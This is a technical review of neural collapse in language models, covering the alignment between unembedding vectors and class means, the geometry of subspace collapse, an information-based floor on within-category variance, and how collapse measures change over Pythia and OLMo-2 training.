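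Full self-duality requires $\alpha_c = 1$ for every token. Uniform duality, a term that Wu and Papyan introduce, requires only that $\alpha_c$ be similar for all tokens. They measure it with the coefficient of variation of the $\alpha_c$.

### Weight tying

Many language models use weight tying, in which one matrix both turns input tokens into vectors and scores output tokens. Weight tying is easy to confuse with self-duality, which is the alignment between a token's unembedding vector and the average of the vectors that leave the last layer just before that token appears. In a tied model, the vector that enters the first layer when the model reads "dog" is the same one that scores "dog" as an output, and this holds exactly from the first training step. Tying does not set the last-layer average for "dog", so a tied model can have any degree of self-duality.

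Wu and Papyan do not say whether their models are tied, but the parameter counts discussed earlier fit only tied models. With separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the largest model would have about 256 million parameters instead of the published 205 million.

Tying the input and unembedding matrices could affect alignment, because it makes the input vector for "dog" the same as its unembedding vector $w_{\text{dog}}$. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of $w_{\text{dog}}$ can remain in the context embedding computed at "dog", even though that context belongs to the class of the next token. Retraining part of the grid with separate matrices would show how much tying affects alignment.

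Another problem is that the formula for $\alpha_c$ subtracts the global mean from the class means but nothing from the unembedding vectors. Guha's measurements suggest that in tied models these vectors often share a large common component. If this component is at right angles to the centred class means and as long as the rest of each unembedding vector, $\alpha_c$ is only 0.71 even when the rest is perfectly aligned. If the component is twice as long, $\alpha_c$ drops to 0.45. A common component has no effect on the predictions, so the published values may understate the alignment relevant to them.

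### Alignment on TinyStories

Wu and Papyan conclude that their models fail to achieve self-duality. Average alignment rises with the number of epochs but shows no meaningful trend with width or depth. The axis marks in an earlier version of the paper by Wu and Papyan give the approximate ranges across the 30 architectures:

| Training | Weight decay | Average alignment | Coefficient of variation |
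|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | Weaker | 0.15 to 0.25 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 1 epoch | Stronger | 0.15 to 0.25 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Between 1 and 10 epochs | Weaker | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Between 1 and 10 epochs | Stronger | 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 10 epochs | Weaker | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 10 epochs | Stronger | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

An alignment of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, and 0.40 to an angle of 66 degrees. Even in the best-aligned models, the angle is therefore closer to 90 degrees than to the 0 degrees of self-duality. Stronger weight decay makes little difference to alignment after one epoch of training but raises it in longer runs.

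These averages are still well above chance. Cosines between random directions cluster more tightly around zero as width grows, so an alignment of 0.3 is 2.4 of their standard deviations from zero in the narrowest models and almost ten in the widest. An average that stays flat across widths therefore increases relative to chance.

The coefficient of variation falls with width but rises with depth in the longer-trained models. Wu and Papyan take the depth trend as a sign that the link between duality and scale is still weak. Part of the fall with training comes from the rising average, since an increase from 0.20 to 0.30 with the same standard deviation lowers the coefficient by a third. The average has no trend with width, so the fall with width must come from the alignments becoming more similar.

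Random variation explains only a little of this spread. In a model of width 64 with an average cosine similarity of 0.2 and a coefficient of variation of 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.3. Random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.125, and subtracting their variance would reduce the 0.3 only to 0.27.

The alignments nevertheless differ greatly between tokens. When the coefficient of variation is 1, the standard deviation is as large as the average. If the alignments followed a normal distribution, about 16% of tokens would then have a negative alignment, meaning that the unembedding vector points away from the class mean. The share would be 5% at a coefficient of 0.6 and 31% at 2.0. Rare tokens could account for many of these cases, because their means average over only a few contexts. A plot of alignment against token frequency would test this.

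### Equal misalignment

Wu and Papyan suggest that uniform duality may fit neural collapse in language models better than self-duality does, and they introduce it by analogy with equinormness and equiangularity. However, those two properties together nearly determine a shape, whereas uniform duality doesn't specify how strong the alignment should be. It holds perfectly whether every token has an alignment of 0.9 or every token has an alignment of 0.1.

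A model can get every context wrong when its unembedding vectors are all equally misaligned with their class means. For example, suppose three class means lie at 120 degrees to one another, every context is exactly on its class mean, and each unembedding vector is turned 75 degrees anticlockwise from its own class mean. Every token then has an alignment of 0.26, and the coefficient of variation is zero. But each class mean is only 45 degrees from another class's unembedding vector, so the model predicts that other class.

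An alignment of 0.26 is less harmful in 1,024 dimensions than in fewer dimensions, because the cosines with unrelated tokens are much smaller. Prediction depends on how a token's alignment compares with the cosines between its class mean and the other unembedding vectors. Uniform duality does not include those other cosines, and it is better described as a measure of consistency than as a form of collapse. Its correlation with validation loss disappears when model size is held fixed, whereas self-duality is correlated with loss even then.

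### Several possible next tokens

If a context can continue in several ways, its embedding has to produce high scores for several tokens, so it usually cannot align exactly with any one unembedding vector. Zhao and colleagues derive the resulting geometry in the unconstrained features model. They collect the scores in a logit matrix $Z = WH$, with a row for each token and a column for each distinct context. The rows of $W$ are the unembedding vectors, and the columns of $H$ are the context embeddings.

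Many pairs of $W$ and $H$ give the same scores, and weight decay selects the pair with the smallest total squared length. To find it, write the singular value decomposition of the logit matrix as

$$Z = A D B^\top,$$

where the columns of $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$. The cheapest pair divides each singular value evenly between tokens and contexts:

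$$W = A D^{1/2} R, \qquad H = R^\top D^{1/2} B^\top,$$

with $R$ an arbitrary rotation. The unembedding vectors and context embeddings are therefore two factors of one matrix, and their directions cannot be chosen independently.

Zhao and colleagues then let weight decay approach zero in a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. The scores grow without limit, and the directions of both sets of vectors come to depend only on which tokens can follow each context, so contexts with the same set of possible next tokens come to point in the same direction. A part of the scores stays finite and encodes how often each token follows.

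They solve a symmetric case exactly. Suppose that every possible set of $k$ tokens follows exactly one context. The unembedding vectors then form a simplex ETF, and each context embedding points in the direction of the sum of its possible next tokens' unembedding vectors. From this, the cosine between a context and each of those unembedding vectors is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-k}{k(C-1)}},$$

or about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a large vocabulary. With ten possible next tokens, it is only 0.32.

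### An example with three tokens

Take the tokens "dog", "cat" and "bird", and let each context allow two of them. In two dimensions, the unembedding vectors are $(0, 1)$ for "dog", $(-0.87, -0.5)$ for "cat" and $(0.87, -0.5)$ for "bird". The context embeddings are the sums of the vectors for their possible next tokens:

| Context | Possible next tokens | Context embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog, cat | $(-0.87, 0.5)$ |
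| 2 | dog, bird | $(0.87, 0.5)$ |
| 3 | cat, bird | $(0, -1)$ |

Contexts 1 and 2 each have a cosine of 0.5 with the vector for "dog". If the contexts are equally common and their two continuations equally likely, the class mean of "dog" is $(0, 0.5)$, halfway between the two context embeddings. It points in the same direction as the unembedding vector because averaging cancels the parts of the embeddings that belong to the other possible tokens. The same is true for "cat" and "bird". Self-duality is therefore perfect even though the contexts before "dog" have not collapsed and have a variance of 0.75 around their class mean.

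If "dog" now follows context 1 nine times out of ten, the set of possible next tokens is unchanged, so in the limit of vanishing weight decay the directions in the table stay the same. The class means change, however, because they are averages over positions. After centring, the alignments are 0.93 for "dog", 0.71 for "cat" and 0.95 for "bird". The model can reach the lowest possible training loss here, so imperfect alignment alone does not show that training is incomplete.

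Rare tokens may be affected more. If a token follows only one context in the data, its class mean is that context's embedding, and there is no averaging across contexts to cancel the components along other tokens' directions. In the symmetric geometry, if ten tokens can follow that context, the token's alignment would be about 0.32 before centring.

### Broad and fine distinctions

Alignment can also be imperfect when all frequencies are equal. Suppose every context is equally common and has the same number of equally likely next tokens, and every token can follow $n$ contexts. Suppose also that each context has one score for all its possible next tokens and a lower score for all other tokens. Zhao and colleagues prove that the limiting scores have this form in the symmetric case, and they find it a good approximation in other cases.

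Let $a_{ck}$ be the entry of $A$ for token $c$ and singular direction $k$. It follows from the factors above that along this direction

$$\text{unembedding vector: } \sqrt{s_k}\,a_{ck}, \qquad \text{class mean: } \tfrac{1}{n}\,s_k^{3/2}\,a_{ck}.$$

The class mean is the unembedding vector stretched by $s_k/n$ in each direction $k$. If all the singular values are equal, as in the symmetric example, the two are perfectly aligned. Otherwise the class mean leans towards the directions with large singular values. For example, a token with equal weights on one direction with singular value 10 and a hundred directions with singular value 1 has an alignment of 0.57.

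Later work from the same group suggests what these directions represent. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses the table of which tokens can follow which contexts, centred so that each column sums to zero. For a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the direction with the largest singular value separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals.

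If the same holds in real text, class means should exaggerate broad distinctions compared with the unembedding vectors. For example, the class means of "dog" and "cat" would be closer in direction than their unembedding vectors. One could check this in the TinyStories models after centring both sets of vectors.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also grouped 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent short contexts from TinyStories by the signs of their coordinates on the five largest singular directions. Contexts such as "want to" and "have to" fell into the same group as infinitive verbs, and contexts containing "was so" or "was very" fell into the same group as adjectives.

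The theory predicts this kind of match, but the coordinates come from the table of word occurrences, not from a trained model. For GPT-2, Zhao and Thrampoulidis obtained the context coordinates by projecting context embeddings onto the singular directions of the unembedding matrix. This is not an independent test of alignment, because the method itself makes the context coordinates depend on the unembedding matrix.

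The most direct test of the theory is small. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 128 on about 400 distinct contexts with a vocabulary of 104 words, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The similarities among contexts and among words closely resembled the predicted patterns, but the comparison did not include class means.

The TinyStories grid is far from meeting these conditions, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis list the case of fewer dimensions than tokens as an open problem. The theory therefore explains how misalignment can arise at the optimum but does not predict the measured values of 0.15 to 0.40.

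### Alignment when contexts remain spread out

Variation among contexts with the same next token is another reason to expect misalignment. If the context vectors for each token are normally distributed around their class mean, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for every token, then by a standard result in statistics the best unembedding vector for token $c$ is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, up to a vector shared by all tokens. The inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which context vectors vary a lot without a change in the next token.

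For example, suppose two classes have means $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best unembedding vectors point along $(1/9, 1)$ and its opposite, so their alignment with the class means is 0.78. Perfect self-duality would make this classifier worse because it would give too much weight to the noisier axis. In the models that Abrahao measured, context accounts for most of the variance, so alignment may be low partly because the output matrix compensates for this variation.

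The best score also includes the logarithm of the token's frequency. A model without biases has to produce this term through the unembedding vector, for instance through that vector's dot product with the global mean. The centred class mean need not contain a matching component, and this mismatch would also lower the alignment.

Abrahao reports that unembedding vectors and class means vary together across tokens in pretrained models. This result is weaker than self-duality, because two sets of vectors can have the same pattern of similarities without pointing in the same directions. Abrahao also takes the class means from the second-to-last layer rather than the last.

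### Agreement with the nearest class mean

Nearest-centre agreement is a behavioural test of alignment, because it compares predictions instead of angles. Wu and Papyan compute it over the $N_{\text{val}}$ positions of the validation stories:

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{val}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c\, w_c^\top h_i = \arg\min_c\, \|h_i - \mu_c\|\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the model's top token is also the token with the closest class mean, and 0 otherwise. The earlier expansion of the squared distance shows that the nearest-centre rule is also a linear classifier, with the class means in place of the unembedding vectors and a bias that depends on the lengths of the means. Agreement measures how often the two classifiers choose the same token.

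In Wu and Papyan's plots, the two classifiers agree at roughly 10 to 30% of positions, with the best models at about 30%. These percentages treat the axis marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as fractions. The axis label has a percent sign, but the values are almost certainly fractions because the formula gives a number between 0 and 1.

Wu and Papyan note that agreement is far above random chance. Two uniform random choices among 29,233 tokens would match 0.003% of the time. This is a very weak baseline, because the classifiers could exceed it just by both predicting common tokens often. Shuffling the nearest-centre predictions among positions would give a fairer baseline, because it preserves how often the rule predicts each token.

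Agreement improves with width, depth and longer training. At some depths it levels off or falls as width increases, but this stops happening with further training. Stronger weight decay also improves agreement. After one epoch, the plot's axis marks reach 0.3 with the stronger setting, compared with 0.2 with the weaker one.

The rise with width occurs even though average alignment has no such trend. One possible reason is that cosines between unrelated vectors shrink toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, so the same alignment distinguishes a token more clearly from its competitors. More equal vector lengths or less variation within classes could also contribute.

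Low agreement is not necessarily a sign of poor alignment, because the nearest-centre rule ignores token frequency. Suppose that every class has the same variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. The most probable token is then the one with the largest value of

$$\log N_c - \frac{\|h - \mu_c\|^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

A rule that includes token frequency chooses a token 1,000 times as common as another unless the squared distance to the rarer token's centre is smaller by more than $2\tau^2 \log 1000 \approx 13.8\,\tau^2$. The nearest-centre rule would choose the rarer token whenever its centre is closer. Adding the frequency term to the nearest-centre rule and recomputing agreement would show how many of the disagreements are due to token frequency.

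Agreement also differs from accuracy, because the formula never uses the actual next token. If both classifiers choose "cat" when the next token is "dog", they agree but are both wrong. If a model is right at 60 of 100 positions and the nearest-centre rule agrees with it at 30, the rule could be right at anywhere from 0 to 70 positions, depending on where the agreements fall. The definition does not imply a correlation between agreement and validation loss, so finding one is an empirical result.

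## Why language data limit collapse

In ordinary text, the same token follows contexts that differ in what else could have come next. The representations of these contexts therefore stay separate even in a model that gets every next-token probability right. This can happen with as few as two contexts and two tokens.

### Two contexts and two tokens

Suppose that the two contexts are equally common and that their embeddings lie a distance $D$ apart. Token $a$ follows the first context with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and token $b$ follows in all other cases. With the first context at 0 and the second at $D$ on a line,

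$$\mu_a = (1-p)D, \qquad \mu_b = pD, \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \sigma_b^2 = p(1-p)D^2.$$

The means are $|2p-1|D$ apart, so the standard CDNV is

$$V_0(a,b) = \frac{2p(1-p)D^2}{2(2p-1)^2D^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

The distance $D$ cancels, so moving the contexts further apart does not lower the CDNV. The CDNV is 0.75 at $p = 0.75$, the rate at which a comma follows "Once upon a time" in TinyStories. It falls to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and reaches zero only at $p = 1$.

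A good model also can't give both contexts the same embedding. At $p = 0.75$, it has to give $a$ a probability of 75% in the first context and 25% in the second. If the embeddings were identical, the best it could do would be to predict 50% for each token in both contexts, and its loss would rise from 0.562 to 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

A similar limit holds for any number of contexts in any number of dimensions. Take all positions where the next token is $a$ or $b$. For each context, let $q$ be the true probability of $a$, given that one of the two comes next, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$. The difference between the class means is the covariance of $q$ and $h$ divided by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of two standard deviations, the means can only be so far apart, and

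$$\text{share of variance within the two tokens} \;\geq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}.$$

The example with two contexts reaches this bound, with a share of $4p(1-p)$, or 75% at $p = 0.75$. Occasional ambiguity has a much smaller effect. If the context determines the choice at 90% of positions and makes both options equally likely at the rest, with $\bar q = 0.5$, the minimum share is only 10%, which corresponds to a CDNV of 0.028.

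Exact collapse would require every context before a given token to have the same embedding. If "dog" and "cat" can both follow one context, and "cat" and "bird" can both follow another, then the contexts of all three tokens must share one embedding. Chains like this probably link most of a vocabulary. An exactly collapsed model would make the same prediction for all the linked contexts, so it could do little better than predict overall token frequencies.

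### Subspace collapse

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and colleagues describe a weaker kind of collapse, which they call subspace collapse, that can occur even when contexts have several possible next tokens. The representations of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge, except along the directions that encode how likely each of those tokens is.

It follows from the limit of vanishing weight decay discussed in the section on alignment, where the matrix of scores splits into a finite part and a growing one:

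$$Z_\lambda \approx Z^{\text{in}} + r(\lambda)\,Z^{\text{mm}}, \qquad r(\lambda) \to \infty \text{ as } \lambda \to 0.$$

The first part sets the odds among a context's possible next tokens. If $z$ and $z'$ can both follow context $j$, with probabilities $p_{jz}$ and $p_{jz'}$, their scores differ by $\log(p_{jz}/p_{jz'})$. The second part separates possible tokens from impossible ones by giving all possible next tokens of a context the same score, at least 1 above that of every other token. Of all matrices that do this, it has the smallest sum of singular values, a criterion that favours using few directions. The second part eventually determines the directions of the embeddings.

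Suppose we add to the example a third token, $c$, that never follows either of the first two contexts. Let the unembedding vectors be $(1, 1)$ for $a$, $(1, -1)$ for $b$ and $(-1, 0)$ for $c$, and place the two contexts at $(x, 0.55)$ and $(x, -0.55)$. The score of $a$ is then 1.1 higher than that of $b$ in the first context and 1.1 lower in the second, which gives the 3 to 1 odds that $p = 0.75$ requires. Raising $x$ makes $c$ less likely without changing those odds. As $x$ goes from 1 to 100, the angle between the two contexts shrinks from 58 degrees to 0.6, while the distance between them stays at 1.1. The two contexts coincide when projected onto the first axis.

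The average CDNV over pairs can fall a long way even when the ambiguous pairs do not improve. Suppose that $c$ always follows a third context, at $(-x, 0)$. As $x$ goes from 1 to 100, the standard CDNV of $a$ and $c$ falls from 0.028 to 0.000003, but that of $a$ and $b$ stays at 0.75. The within-token share of the total variance can also become tiny, because the total includes the large distance to $c$. Ambiguity therefore prevents complete collapse, but it cannot alone explain why context accounts for most of the variance in the models that Abrahao measured.

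Subspace collapse does not produce collapse by token, because most tokens belong to several sets of possible continuations. "Dog" may follow one context that also allows "cat" and another that also allows "ball", and the representations of these contexts keep different directions. The two kinds of collapse coincide when every context has a single possible next token.

The theory rests on strong assumptions:

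- The context embeddings are free variables.
- The width is at least the size of the vocabulary (one less is enough).
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
- Vanishing weight decay is a fair substitute for very long training without weight decay. Mathematicians have proved this equivalence only for certain convex problems, and this problem is not convex.

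Zhao and colleagues first checked the theory on free vectors, with 10 tokens, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts. They trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The vectors kept growing, but the part of the scores that sets the odds stayed close to its predicted finite value. Vectors for contexts with the same possible next tokens ended up pointing in the same direction.

They then trained transformers on three small datasets. The simplest had 16 distinct contexts, 30 tokens and three possible next tokens per context. The second, described in the section on alignment, had about 400 contexts from simplified TinyStories. In that dataset, the contexts "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up with similar embeddings because similar words can follow both.

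The third dataset was a sample of 100 stories with a vocabulary of 128 tokens and about 100,000 distinct six-token contexts. It was too large to compute the exact prediction, so they compared the embeddings of a 12-layer transformer with a simpler proxy, the overlap between sets of possible next tokens. Embeddings of contexts with identical sets aligned closely, and those of contexts with no next token in common had low similarity.

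In all three cases the width exceeded the vocabulary size, but in the TinyStories grid it is far smaller. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art models do not reach the lowest possible loss. Real text is also difficult because the limiting directions depend only on which tokens ever follow a context, and a single typo in the training data changes that set. Training probably stops long before such rare continuations matter much.

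### An information floor for two tokens

Abrahao approaches the limit from the information that a context provides. The result concerns a category of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the contexts that come before them:

$$D_k \;\geq\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I.$$

- $D_k$ is the mean squared distance of these context embeddings from their common mean. For two equally common contexts a distance $D$ apart, it is $D^2/4$.
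- $q(h)$ is now the model's own probability for $a$, given that the next token is $a$ or $b$. It equals $1/(1+e^{-u^\top h})$, where $u = w_a - w_b$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors.
- $\bar q$ is the average of $q(h)$ over the contexts.
- $I$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q(h)$ from $\bar q$. It measures how much the context tells the model about which of the two tokens comes next, from 0 to at most 0.693 nats.
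- $R$ is an upper limit on the length of $u$.

The proof combines three inequalities. The first says that predictions must vary if they carry information. The KL divergence of $q$ from $\bar q$ is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/(\bar q(1-\bar q))$, and averaging over contexts gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) \geq \bar q(1-\bar q)\,I.$$

The second relates probabilities to scores. The logistic curve has a slope of at most $1/4$, so a change in the score difference $u^\top h$ changes $q$ by at most a quarter as much:

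$$\mathrm{Var}(q) \leq \tfrac{1}{16}\,\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h).$$

The third relates scores to embeddings. The variance along a single direction cannot exceed the total variance, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h) \leq R^2 D_k.$$

For example, let $\bar q = 0.5$, $I = 0.2$ nats and $R = 4$. The variance of $q$ is then at least $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, the variance of the score difference is at least $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$, and $D_k$ is at least $0.8/16 = 0.05$.

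The value 0.05 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. In a model of width 1,024 whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, the average squared length of an embedding is about 1,024, so 0.05 would be negligible. The model can also lower the floor by lengthening $u$, since doubling $R$ divides the floor by four. The result therefore puts no lower limit on the CDNV or on a variance share.

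### What happened in trained models

Abrahao tested the floor on the same four models used in the Pile check, comparing the variance of the score difference for each category's dominant pair of tokens with $16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$. This comparison leaves out the third inequality. The categories were either k-means clusters, with 20 or 50 groups, or parts of speech.

The inequality held in all 286 pairs. It had to hold, because it is a theorem and both sides come from the same scores, so this result checks the calculation rather than the theory. The rank correlation between the variance and the information was 0.94, but some of this is expected because both depend on the same score differences.

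The size of the gap is more informative. The median variance was 21 times the floor. In the symmetric example with two contexts, the ratio is 2.3 at $p = 0.75$, 8 at $p = 0.99$ and 21 at $p = 0.9995$. The second inequality uses the steepest slope of the logistic curve, but the curve is almost flat when a context nearly settles the choice, so large differences in score hardly change the probability. Real pairs may exceed the floor for the same reason, although unequal token frequencies also affect the ratio.

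A second set of tests separates two kinds of spread within a category: that among the class means of its tokens, and the total spread of its contexts. These vectors come from layer $L-1$, one before the last. Abrahao estimated the information for each category as the entropy of the model's average prediction among its tokens minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The rank correlation between this estimate and the spread of the class means was positive in every case:

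| Model | 10 groups | 20 groups | 50 groups | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Some categories might have both a large spread and high information because they contain many tokens or very frequent ones. Abrahao therefore controlled for the number of token types, the category's total frequency and the entropy of its average prediction. The partial correlation between spread and information was 0.755 for 157 categories pooled from the four models, with 50 groups each. It was 0.773 on the larger sample of about 25,000 token types.

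Total variance showed no consistent relation to information. With ten groups, the correlation between them ranged from −0.19 to +0.52 across the models, and on the larger sample from −0.72 to +0.83. The floor bounds total variance but seems to have little influence on it in practice. Total variance also includes whatever else the model encodes about the context, which could easily hide the effect.

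Because the information estimate comes from the model's own predictions, the correlation could be circular. To check this, Abrahao replaced the model's predictions with counts from the corpus and found a pooled partial correlation of 0.68. Abrahao also used the information estimated from one model to predict the spread of class means in another. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median of 0.76. This second test used parts of speech, with only about 11 categories per model.

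The relation also held for categories of meaning from WordNet and, on a sample of the Pile, for the finer groupings. At the last layer, it held in three of the four models but not in GPT-2, where a few extreme dimensions dominate.

The correlation is therefore real, but it is not evidence of an obstacle to token-level collapse. If the context strongly predicts the next token, the contexts before different tokens must differ, and one would expect the class means to lie further apart. In the example with two contexts, the variance between the means is $(2p-1)^2D^2/4$, which grows with $p$ at a fixed distance. Neural collapse also involves this separation between classes. The categories with the widest spread, which include determiner-like tokens and tokens that begin sentences, fit this explanation because knowing the context reduces the uncertainty within them from 2–4 nats to 0.2–0.6.

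### What the floor forbids

The floor applies to the spread of a whole category, and the distance between token means can account for all of that spread. If every context before "dog" lies at one point and every context before "cat" lies at another, the category is spread out even though each token's contexts have collapsed. The floor therefore rules out collapse of the category to a single point, but by itself it does not rule out token-level collapse.

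In the symmetric example, the floor and the CDNV even move in opposite directions:

| $p$ | Information $I$ (nats) | Floor on $D_k$ with $R = 4$ | Standard CDNV of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.033 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.159 | 0.010 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0 |

The floor is highest when the context fully determines the token, which is also when the tokens can collapse completely. Ambiguity rules out complete token-level collapse, and it depends on how uncertain the token remains once the context is known.

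Abrahao acknowledges that the floor applies to the total spread and does not determine which component must supply it, but still interprets the remaining within-class variation as required to store conditional information. The proof does not support this interpretation for the variation within each token. A separate argument from ambiguity could partly support it, since contexts before the same token must differ if they allow different alternatives.

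Abrahao proves the floor only for two tokens and conjectures that in general $D_k \geq c\,I/R^2$, where $R$ is now an upper bound on the distance between each token's unembedding vector and the category average. The constant $c$ is expected to shrink roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the number of tokens, so the floor for a category of 500 tokens would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than for two.

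A different argument proves the conjecture with a constant that does not shrink. Let $q(h)$ stand for the model's probabilities over all tokens in the category, and let $m_k$ be the mean embedding. No fixed set of probabilities has a smaller average KL divergence from the predictions than their own average, so $I$ is at most the average divergence of $q(h)$ from $q(m_k)$. For softmax probabilities, that divergence is at most $\frac{1}{2}R^2\|h-m_k\|^2$, because its curvature in any direction is a variance of token scores and cannot exceed $R^2$. Averaging over contexts gives

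$$D_k \geq \frac{2I}{R^2}.$$

In the earlier numerical example, each of the two unembedding vectors is at most 2 away from their average, so this bound is $2 \times 0.2/4 = 0.1$, twice the original floor. The limit on category collapse therefore holds for categories of any size, but it still does not restrict collapse within each token.

### Unique and repeated contexts

The argument from ambiguity assumes that a context can have more than one next token. In a finite training set, this happens only if the context occurs more than once. Zhao and colleagues point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts rarely repeat, so most have one-hot labels, with probability 1 for the token that followed and 0 for all others. For these contexts, $p = 1$ and the lower limit on the CDNV is zero.

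Long sequences of tokens rarely repeat. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the 334 billion tokens of the Pile for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific texts written after its collection. The Pile contained only 2% of the ten-token sequences and almost none of the 100-token sequences. The longest match ending at a given position averaged 4.7 tokens. Repeated contexts should therefore mostly affect the first few positions in a chunk, and only 0.4% of the positions in a 2,048-token chunk have fewer than ten tokens of context.

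Copied text is the main exception. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the documents in the Pile's validation set share a 50-token sequence with the training data. One passage from a software licence occurs about 45,000 times. The next token is usually copied too, so copying does not necessarily create ambiguity, but the next tokens can differ where the shared passage ends.

Full collapse is theoretically possible if all labels are one-hot. The proof by Súkeník and colleagues for very deep transformers requires balanced classes and the same label for identical contexts. Their reduction to an unconstrained features model can also handle identical contexts with different labels by forcing them to share an embedding, but the proof of collapse no longer applies. Súkeník and colleagues also require an inner dimension at least two more than twice the vocabulary size, which is 58,468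 for TinyStories.

To reach such a solution on real text, a model would have to become nearly certain of every next token in the training data, which means memorising arbitrary choices wherever the writer could have continued differently. The largest model that Wu and Papyan trained has less than half a parameter per training position. This suggests that full memorisation would be difficult, but it does not prove that the model is too small, because many tokens are easy to predict and need little memorisation.

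A single recorded continuation is also weak evidence that no other was possible. For each position in held-out text, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, looked up the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in 360 billion tokens of the Pile. Half of these runs were about six tokens or shorter. For more than half of the positions, the run had only one continuation in the Pile, but that continuation matched the actual next token only about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatches arise because the search ignores everything before the matching run, so the next token may be less uncertain given the full context.

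How often the model sees the same text determines whether the one-hot labels or the underlying probabilities matter. With many passes and enough capacity, the model can lower its training loss by memorising the one recorded continuation of each context. In a single pass, it always predicts text it has not yet trained on, so its best prediction is the true distribution of next tokens given the context. Ambiguity about the next token therefore limits collapse even if no context repeats. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to training on fresh text.

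The TinyStories models trained for ten passes fall between these two cases. A training loss well below the validation loss would be a sign of memorisation, but Wu and Papyan report only the validation loss.

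## Changes over the course of training

The checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 make it possible to measure changes during training. In most of these runs, contexts with the same next token are grouped most tightly at some point in roughly the first thousand steps, when the models still predict badly.

### Six Pythia runs

Abrahao found that the category share rises early, falls and, in most sizes, partly recovers:

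| Stage | Steps | Tokens | Category share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 16 | Up to 34 million | About 0.03 |
| Jump | 32 to 64 | 67 to 134 million | Rises severalfold |
| Peak | 64 to 512 | 0.13 to 1.1 billion | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Minimum | 4,000 to 32,000 | 8 to 67 billion | 0.057 to 0.065 |
| End | 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.046 to 0.114 |

The jump comes between steps 32 and 64 in every model with checkpoints in that window, regardless of size. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the shared timing could come from the data or from the training recipe.

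The context share moves in the opposite direction, falling to its lowest point of the run, between 0.66 and 0.68, around the peak and later rising above 0.83. Dividing it by twice the remaining variance, as before, gives a token-level CDNV of about 1.0 around the peak and 2.4 or more later. By this measure, the models move away from token-level collapse for most of training, while their validation loss keeps improving.

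After the minimum, the category share rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six models. In Pythia-160M, it rises from 0.065 at step 4,000 to 0.114 at the end. Pythia-6.9B's share rises by a factor of only 1.12, but this model has few checkpoints and Abrahao measured it on a smaller set of tokens. Pythia-1B is the clear exception. Its share declines after the peak, apart from a small rise near step 64,000, and ends at 0.046. Abrahao has no explanation for this.

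The choice of categories cannot explain the early peak, because the k-means categories favour late checkpoints. The same bias could exaggerate the recovery, however.

### The OLMo-2 run

OLMo-2 provides a check on this point. The k-means shares for the 1-billion-parameter model follow a similar course:

| Training tokens | Category share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 billion | 0.201 |
| 21 billion | 0.083 |
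| 1.3 trillion | 0.124 |
| 4 trillion | 0.108 |
| After annealing | 0.104 |

Annealing is a final stage of training in which the learning rate falls towards zero. When Abrahao grouped the tokens by part of speech instead, the share peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084. These categories do not depend on the final checkpoint, and the recovery is proportionally even larger, so k-means did not cause it, at least in this run.

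The results met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had fixed in advance. These were the early peak, the minimum followed by a partial recovery, and the dip in the context share, which fell from 0.988 to 0.725 and then rose to 0.803. The fourth criterion required the category-level CDNV to rise by a factor of 1.3, but it rose from 3.33 to 4.05, a factor of 1.21.

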